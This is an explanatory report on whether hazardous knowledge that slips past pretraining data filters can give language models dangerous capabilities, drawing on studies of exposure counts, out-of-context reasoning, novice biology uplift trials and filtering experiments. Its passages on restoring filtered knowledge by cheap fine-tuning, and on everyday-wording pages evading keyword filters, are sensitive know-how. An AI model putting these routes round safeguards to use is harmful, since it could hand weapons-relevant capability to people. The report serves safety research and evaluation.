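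A translation can preserve every fact in a document, but how much it counts as another exposure to that document depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients that models compute for 1,000 English web texts and for altered versions of them, including translations into Chinese, French and German. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

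The comparison is useful because, for a small and simple training step, training on text A changes the log-probability of text B by approximately:

change in log P(B) ≈ learning rate × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If the gradients have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, training on the translation lowers the loss on the original about 30% as much as training on the original itself.

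In small models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language, and a text's gradient was often no closer to its translation's than to that of an unrelated English text. In more capable models, the gradients of a text and its translation were clearly more alike. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that texts with the same meaning act increasingly like exact copies as models improve.

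However, they did not test whether the models could recall any facts, and two gradients can also align because the texts share a topic. In the direct test by Gaber and colleagues, an exposure in another language helped far less than one in the same language, even in the larger model. Both studies suggest that translations matter more in larger models, but neither shows that a translation counts as a full exposure for a frontier model.

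### Rewriting by the developer

Developers also create new versions of documents themselves. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model with one trillion parameters, gives the clearest published comparison. The model's developers split long documents into segments, had a language model rewrite each segment in varied styles and from different perspectives, and joined the results. They then checked that each new version kept the meaning of its source.

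To see whether this worked better than repetition, they trained an early version of the model in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Epochs | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiki text | 10 | 23.76% |
| Text rewritten once | 10 | 27.39% |
| Text rewritten ten times | 1 | 28.94% |

Each method exposes the model to a fact about ten times, provided that the rewrites keep the fact. The difference in accuracy therefore reflects how much the model learned from ten exposures rather than a difference in the number of exposures.

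Most of the improvement came from rewriting the text once, even though the model was then trained on that same version ten times, so variety may not be the main explanation. The rewritten style may have been easier to learn from, or closer to the style of the questions. The report gives no accuracy for the model before this training, so the table cannot show how much any single exposure contributed to accuracy.

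Other evidence on variety is mixed. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers used fine-tuning, not pretraining, to teach a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first nineteen facts if trained on varied examples, but 2.9% if trained on repeated statements. In Hubble, by contrast, training on reworded exam questions did not help models answer the originals.

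For the full training run, the Kimi K2 developers rewrote each collection at most twice. They also turned mathematical documents into "learning notes" and translated some into English. An auditor cannot reliably find such versions by searching for the original wording, so the developer needs to record which source each one came from. Otherwise, someone could remove a hazardous document but leave its rewrites in the dataset.

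### Following one article through training

Suppose a filter misses one article about Orlebeck. The developer rewrites it twice, the maximum used for Kimi K2, and trains on all three versions for four epochs, as in *Loop the Loopies!*. Neither report describes this combination, but each number comes from a real training run. The last row adds the assumption that two near-copies survive deduplication and go through the same process.

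| Case | Copies | Versions of each | Epochs | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the article | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four epochs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Four epochs and two rewrites | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The same, with two near-copies | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |

In the web-text experiment by Lu and Zhang, recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. The article's exposure count starts well below that range and stays there if only repeated epochs are counted. Adding two rewrites brings the count to the lower end of the range, and adding two near-copies brings it well inside.

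This applies only to facts that every version keeps. If one rewrite leaves out the dough's resting time and the other keeps it, that detail gets eight exposures instead of twelve. A summary that keeps the general idea of a procedure but drops its quantities would add exposures only for the general idea, which is the less useful part.

Twelve exposures also don't guarantee recall, because the number a model needs depends heavily on its size, its training and how recall is tested. The example shows only that steps developers already use can expose a model repeatedly to an article that enters the dataset once, a case that single-exposure experiments don't cover.

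### Learning a document or looking it up

A chatbot can also repeat a document that it never trained on. With web search, a program fetches pages while the model is answering and places their text in the prompt. The model's parameters do not change, so the number of exposures does not matter, and one page is enough if the search finds it. Filtering the training data does not remove that page from the web.

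The invented disease "bixonimania" shows how easily people can confuse the two routes. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini described the disease as real, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it.

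In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data, pointing to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. But she also recalls that the chatbots picked up the posts "immediately" and mentions that today's systems take in live information from the internet.

Given the timing, the first answers more likely came from search than from pretraining. The first blog post dates from mid-March 2024 and the first preprint from 26 April. For a model to learn about the disease in pretraining, its developer would have had to collect the pages, train on them and release the result within weeks. Search could retrieve the pages immediately, and Fortune (2023) had reported the previous October that paying ChatGPT users could browse the web and that Microsoft's Bing Chat offered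 similar access. No published search logs confirm that the chatbots used search for these answers.

Later answers about bixonimania may or may not have come from training. By then, a peer-reviewed paper had cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, so newer models may have trained on several sources. Even if they learned about the disease in training, the case would not show that one document was enough.

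An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned should therefore switch search off. With search on, the test is unreliable because the model can choose whether to search, according to OpenAI's documentation, and Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots make this choice inconsistently. The auditor can also test a model whose training data ends before the document appeared. If that model gives the same answer with search off, it must have guessed the answer or learned it somewhere else.

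## From a remembered fact to a dangerous capability

A model that has learned a fact from one document may still be unable to help anyone cause harm with it. The worry about missed documents rests on four premises:

1. The document contains a decisive piece of information, which the user lacks and cannot easily find elsewhere.
2. The model stores that information during training.
3. A user can get the information out of the model in a usable form.
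4. The information lets the user do something they could not otherwise have done.

Suppose a baker's Orlebeck plum bread keeps coming out dense because the dough rests for two hours instead of nine. If only one leaflet gives the right resting time, and a model has memorized it and gives it when the baker asks what went wrong, that single document has enabled the baker to fix the bread. The same fact would not help someone who cannot knead dough or control an oven.

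All four premises must hold, so their probabilities multiply:

P(the document gives real help) = P(decisive) × P(stored) × P(elicited) × P(useful)

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. If each were 50%, to take an illustrative figure, the document would give real help in about 6% of cases. A developer who has missed many documents would have to add up the chances for all of them.

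The exposure experiments mostly concern storage. They suggest that small models seldom recall a fact after one exposure, but that repeated epochs, copies and rewrites can supply many more exposures. The other three premises need different evidence.

### Facts and methods come from different documents

Whether one document can be decisive depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents a model relies on when it states a fact and when it works through a calculation. They gave two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions each. The maths questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

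Instead of retraining the models without each document, the researchers used influence functions to estimate how much each one affected the probability of an answer:

influence ≈ (gradient of the answer's log-probability) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the document's log-probability)

H describes the curvature of the training loss as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would noticeably worsen the model's predictions on other training text.

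The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each answer. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence slope calculations with different numbers too, and many of these documents explained the method in code or formulas. Answers to different factual questions mostly relied on different documents.

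These documents contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so the sample may have missed rare documents that were important for the maths questions. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so clearly relevant. Contrary to what they might have expected, the top-ranked documents in the larger model accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on maths than on facts. This could be noise, or a fact may need to appear in many places before a model memorises it, which would fit the exposure curves.

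*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) offers some related support, reporting that particular kinds of training sequences improve particular reasoning skills. However, its "procedural data" consists of sequences generated by simple algorithms, not written instructions.

If the maths results carry over to other subjects, a model learns how to scale a recipe or diagnose a failed loaf from many texts, none of them decisive. A detail such as the nine-hour rest is more like the answer to a factual question. One missed document would therefore matter most when a model has already learned the general method from harmless text and lacks only a specific detail.

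### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model can sometimes work out such a detail without reading it anywhere. Suppose a filter removes the Orlebeck leaflet, but a diary says the town's bakers mix the dough at six in the morning, and a postcard says the bread goes into the oven at three in the afternoon. Together, these imply that the dough rests for nine hours. When a model draws on its training data in this way, with none of the relevant documents in the prompt, researchers call it out-of-context reasoning.

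Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between code-named places, such as "City 50337", and known cities. A distance and a rough compass direction leave a long arc of possible locations, so no single example reveals the place, but arcs from several known cities cross near one point. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the model could not just copy the location of a close neighbour.

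The researchers trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples about five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. In multiple-choice questions about local food, they gave the correct option an average probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

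In other tasks, which used numbers, models trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write a function's definition as code and find an input that gives a particular output. In another task, models trained on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time assigned a higher probability to the figure 80% than models trained on a 70% coin did. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples.

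The ability was unreliable. Models struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly when they had to identify two unnamed functions from mixed examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that judgment may no longer hold.

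Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to explain patterns in later examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several other cases, including a model fine-tuned on insecure code that could say its code was insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds that began to act more generally as if it were living in that century. These cases show that models can generalize from indirect evidence, but they concern a model's behaviour rather than missing technical details.

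Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. They did not look for the smallest number that would work, but a single document containing one such hint would almost certainly not have been enough for the model to identify the city. Filtering out the one page that states a fact may still not make a model safer, because the model could still infer the fact if enough hints remain in pages that the filter has no reason to remove.

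Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter. Pretraining data contains far more irrelevant text than these special datasets, which could make hints harder to combine. But its variety could help a model combine them, as Treutlein and colleagues point out.

### Stating a fact and using it

Even when a document states the decisive fact, a model may be able to repeat it but not apply it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, the fine-tuning study that also found that learning from varied examples lasted longer than learning from repeated statements. For each invented fact, they asked five kinds of question that had not appeared in training. One fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when it cools below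 −10 °C.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | When is zorvathine solid and when is it liquid? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does zorvathine do at temperatures under −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn a solid piece into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
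| Counterfactual | How does its response to cooling differ from an ordinary metal's? | It would melt |

The researchers graded every answer in two ways. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the relevant fact. A model that answered the flask question by saying zorvathine melts below −10 °C would pass only the lenient test. A large difference between the two scores means a model can often state a fact without using it correctly.

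When training repeated one statement in two fixed formats, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy. With 24 varied examples of the fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. This was true of both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. The models trained on repeated statements had the most trouble with application, composition and counterfactual questions. Eight times as much of the same training did not consistently help.

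Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which could have given the models practice for the test. The researchers then tried 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it directly. The gap still shrank, from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so varied wording seems to help even without examples of applying the fact. But most of the invented facts contradicted common knowledge, and a plausible technical detail might be easier to apply.

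A document repeated over several epochs resembles the repeated statements. If the developer rewrites the document, the new versions resemble the varied examples instead, so rewriting may make a missed fact easier to use as well as add exposures.

A model that fails to use a fact has not necessarily lost it. After learning twenty facts from repeated statements, the models failed every question about some of the earlier ones. In 54 such cases, a median of 69% of the original gain in the fact's log-probability remained. Most of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the earlier facts.

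In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) also found that varied text helps. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about each one in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches of about 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text, then tested them with four-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the source document.

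Training on the documents raised accuracy, especially in larger models. Training on structured lists of facts about the events helped least, even though the model had memorized most of the lists. The format may not be the only cause, because the set of lists was also much smaller and the model trained on it more times.

These accuracy gains probably overstate how many specific facts the models learned, because accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events the researchers had left out of training. The models may have learned what these invented stories tend to contain, or the stories may have overlapped more than the researchers intended.

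Further training can make rote memories more usable. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token. They then gave the token a meaning by fine-tuning the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as who someone's mother is. Afterwards, the models could answer similar questions about the other pairs.

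The result depended on how well the model had memorized the pairs. In a test with 100 invented facts about authors, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by rote for six epochs, then for one epoch on questions about 50 of the facts. It answered 89% of reworded questions correctly, compared with 35% when the rote training lasted three epochs. After ten epochs of rote training, training on a question about one fact was enough to reach 75%.

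Someone who knew one fact from a set might therefore be able to fine-tune an open-weight model to make other facts in the set easier to elicit. But the method relied on several passes over neatly formatted pairs, which is very different from one exposure in the middle of pretraining.

Combining facts remained difficult even with this method. The model learned that one person was another's mother and, separately, where the child had studied. It then had to say where the mother's child had studied. Accuracy rose from 14% without rote training to 36% with twenty epochs of it, but was 95% when both facts were in the prompt. A user who already has a document may therefore get better help by pasting it into the prompt than by relying on what the model learned from it.

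### What novices managed in the laboratory

For a correct and usable answer to be dangerous, it still has to help someone do something. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models provide such help in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, including using a pipette accurately and keeping cells alive.

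Only 5.2% of participants with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the three central tasks. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

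The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The results are evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but a moderate one remains plausible.

The trial results also show that access to knowledge does not ensure success in the lab. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences or materials, and a novice may not recognize such mistakes or know what to ask next.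 Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 becoming available partway through. Much more capable models are now available, so the results do not set an upper limit on how much current models could help a novice. However, the researchers removed one obstacle by using models without safety classifiers. They also provided an equipped laboratory and did not ask participants to obtain materials or carry out the whole process.

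Trials done entirely on a computer have found larger effects. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as those with only the internet. The study used models of about the same generation as the laboratory trial did, so newer technology does not explain the difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two smaller laboratory studies. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of a benefit, and the other, with ten, found an inconclusive trend in favour of AI.

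Some newer trials used later models but did not test laboratory work. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial of cybersecurity tasks with 157 participants, which ended in January 2026. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer Reflection asked novices to write a plan for a biological task with help from either its own Beam model or Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model gave material help, but the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

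Estimating how much a measured benefit would change the risk outside the laboratory requires judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

None of these trials measures the effect of a single training document, because they compare access to a whole model with access to the internet or to another model. If the missed document is still on the web, a determined user can read it directly, and the model mainly saves them the work of finding and understanding it. The model's memory matters more if the document has disappeared or was always hard to find.

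The benefit also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Someone who already has the materials, the skills and most of the method could gain a great deal from one missing detail, and trials with novices are weak evidence of how much a model would help that person.

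## How well filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out

In published experiments, filtering has kept small models from learning much of what they otherwise would about a hazardous subject, with little measurable harm to their other abilities. These experiments all filter out a whole subject, so they give only indirect evidence about a single document.

### How a document filter works

A developer first has to define the unwanted subject, usually by collecting examples. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used the papers released with WMDP, 24,453 on its proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology. Because a filter built only from scientific papers might miss the same material on an ordinary web page, they also had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents.

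The next step is a keyword screen, because running even a small language model over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out scientific terms from the proxy papers, and kept 6,178 that were more common there than in general biology. They treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspicious. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.

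A classifier, here a small language model fine-tuned to sort documents, can then check the suspicious ones. It scores each document from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be about the unwanted subject. It scores long documents in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to reject the whole document.

The developer must also choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. At a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the documents in the shorter final stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a stricter threshold of 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the final-stage documents.

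Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch on what is left, because filtering cannot help a model that has already trained on the removed text. Building and running the full pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

If the unwanted subject were Orlebeck baking, the list of terms might include "plum bread" and "clay lid". The leaflet contains both, so it would go to the classifier. A travel blog that mentions plum bread once and says the dough rests for nine hours contains only one of the terms. It would enter the training data unchecked, even though it includes the most useful detail in the recipe.

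### Precision and filter recall

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes:

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

filter recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

Low precision means the developer loses useful text, and low filter recall means hazardous text gets through. A lower threshold usually improves filter recall but reduces precision.

The list of terms had a filter recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3% on test papers and their rewritten versions. When O'Brien and colleagues added labelled web documents to the test, filter recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%.

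The filter's true recall on web pages could be much lower. The list had already flagged every web document in the test, so it could not miss any of them. The test papers also came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. Neither test measures how often the filter misses a page that discusses the subject in everyday language.

Precision is probably lower in practice too, because hazardous documents are much rarer on the web than in the test. The list alone flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 0.94%. If the classifier made no errors at that threshold, about one in nine of the documents the list flagged would be about the unwanted subject. The rest would include a lot of ordinary biology and medicine.

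The best method also depends on what a developer wants to remove. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques could serve censorship, simple methods such as keyword lists more easily remove specific facts or events, while trained classifiers can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. A keyword list could therefore be a good way to remove a single dangerous fact, but only if the developer knows which words to look for.

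### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their training data was filtered. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a final stage used 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The "strong" filter removed every document that the list of terms flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter was the same in pretraining, but in the final stage it removed a flagged document only if the classifier flagged it too, which kept more harmless science in the data.

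The table shows results on the two stricter versions of WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of language and everyday reasoning.

| Filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
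| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the models' accuracy to about chance when they scored each answer separately, but accuracy stayed about nine or ten points above chance when the options were shown. The models may have learned some of the subject from documents the filter missed, or inferred some answers from general biology. They may also have used clues that remained in the options.

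A filtered model could also score badly because it has had less practice with this kind of test. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them remained. This is evidence that the filtered model knew less.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter barely affected the MMLU score, while the strong one lowered it by 1.7 points. The higher general average with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concluded that developers should usually worry more about filtering too little than too much. However, standard tests could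 miss the loss of specialized knowledge that a working biologist needs.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the proxy papers with errors, then mixed the false versions into the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology helped the models guess better on a multiple-choice test.

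### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Anyone with an open-weight model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP proxy papers for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the original unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

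This is a considerable improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle is smaller for someone who already has the right papers or needs only a small part of the subject.

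Developers may be able to make relearning harder still. *DETER* describes a method that combines filtering with active suppression of a subject during pretraining. To match an unfiltered model's loss on medical text, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of such text as one trained with filtering alone.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage and answer questions about it.

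A model with web search could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, if the information is still online. O'Brien and colleagues also see a benefit for developers who control access to their models. These developers could filter the training data, then give trusted biologists a version connected to a database of the removed material.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

In earlier research, Anthropic tested filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring documents, from matching the names of dangerous substances to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text against a written definition of harmful content. They first tested most of these methods on documents that a language model had written for the purpose.

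They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of mistake and is high only when both precision and filter recall are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × filter recall ÷ (precision + filter recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the full training data. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Chen and colleagues then tried filtering with the small model and using Claude to check what it flagged, but models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The test documents were probably too different from real training data, so a high F1 score on them did not guarantee a useful filter.

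The small model worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, it reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues counted only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

share remaining = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 67%

Filtering removed 33% of the measured knowledge and left about two-thirds. The starting level was low, so small measurement errors have a large effect on that percentage. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and taking the extremes of both gives a reduction of anywhere from 25% to 41%.

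In *Deep Ignorance*, the weak filter lowered accuracy on the full set of WMDP biology questions from 52.8% to 41.2%, which by the same calculation removed about 42% of the score above chance. When the model scored each answer separately on the stricter set, the reduction was about 84%. The choice of test can therefore greatly change how effective filtering appears. *Deep Ignorance* also used different models, data and subjects from the experiment above, so comparing the two results does not show which filter was better.

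Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, prose or code at this threshold. More aggressive filtering mainly risked lowering performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge.

### Filtering as models grow

Neither experiment shows what happens as models get larger. The best recent evidence on this comes from protein language models. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids much as a chatbot learns to predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some had no viral proteins in their training data, and others lacked only narrower groups, such as proteins from viruses that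 infect humans.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 on a correlation scale without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. On other proteins, scores rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. The largest model showed almost no loss on the mutation test for the family that includes influenza. An average over all viruses would hide this difference, and an average over many biology questions could similarly hide that a language model still does well on one dangerous topic.

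Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For a group of proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses, this took up to 0.44 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.6 at 650 million and 24 at 3 billion. The larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but they had more lost performance to recover. The most expensive case cost less than $80 in rented computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

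The largest filtered model also improved when it was fine-tuned on data that the filter had allowed. After training on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a second set of tests. As with the hidden cities in *Connecting the Dots*, the model could still learn about the subject after every direct example had been removed.

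These results come from one type of model, with a single training run for each combination of size and filter. Training was also shorter than is usual for this type of model, and the effect of filtering was still growing when it ended. Proteins may differ from text in how much a model can learn about one example from another.

Maiwald and colleagues selected viral proteins using labels in a public database, and their broadest filter also removed close relatives, so they were testing nearly complete removal. Their study therefore does not show whether larger models need higher filter recall. Complete removal might impair a larger model more, yet the same model might also learn more from the few documents that an imperfect filter misses.

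### What developers disclose

Companies that train the most capable models publish far less about their filters. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only that the data went through a filtering pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU AI Act, adds that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text filtered for "quality and safety". It does not specify the hazardous subjects OpenAI tried to remove, the amount removed or the filter's error rates.

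The summary mentions methods that OpenAI may use to remove illegal content, including keyword rules and classifiers. But a scientific paper can be both hazardous and legal, so an outsider cannot tell from this whether such papers stayed in the training data.

Anthropic's descriptions are similarly brief. The *Claude Fable 5* system card lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's data cleaning and filtering methods but doesn't explain what the classifiers detect. Anthropic uses nearly the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. Neither passage shows whether the company used the filter from its 2025 experiment or a later version.

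The *Beam Model Technical Report* specifies that Reflection filtered out sexual content and some personal data, and describes detection tailored to individual harms as future work. A developer's general statement that it filtered for safety therefore does not necessarily mean that it removed weapons-related knowledge.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model from 2025 is a more explicit example. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes its model card, which says that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. However, Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI technical report that found an implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They also note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computation it used, which makes it hard to tell why some filters work and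 others fail.

There are good reasons to keep some details private, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered dataset as a precaution. But a developer could publish the share of documents removed, the filter's estimated recall and the results of a comparison with an unfiltered model without revealing any hazardous text. Outsiders need at least those figures to judge how many hazardous documents a frontier model is likely to have trained on.

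### Whole subjects and single documents

None of these studies isolates the effect of one document. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million pretraining documents, and the difference between the two models reflects the removal of all of them. A counterfactual test would add documents back one at a time and retrain the model for each.

Even then, a model's WMDP score would barely change. On the version with 1,076 questions, learning one more answer would raise the score by 0.09 percentage points.

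*Deep Ignorance* still gives some indirect evidence. Its filters almost certainly missed some relevant documents, yet the strongly filtered model did no better than chance when it had to score each answer separately, so the missed documents did not teach it much of the subject. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the proxy papers, which include those the question writers had used, also left them below the unfiltered model after two exposures to each paper. This fits the exposure curves for small models.

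Removing a whole subject may also make a missed document less useful. A model that has learned little virology will have trouble applying one leaked detail, even if it remembers it. Removing only the most dangerous papers gives less of this protection, because the model may still learn the background it needs to use whatever the filter misses. In the protein experiments, removing some viral families had little effect on what the models learned about others. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering entire scientific domains can produce durable safeguards, while filtering niche topics has not.

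## What happens when a filter misses some documents

How many documents about a fact get past a filter depends on the filter's error rate and on how many there were to catch. Suppose n documents state the fact, and the filter catches each one with probability r, its filter recall. If its mistakes are independent, so that missing one document makes it no more likely to miss another, then:

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − rⁿ

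average number that get through = n × (1 − r)

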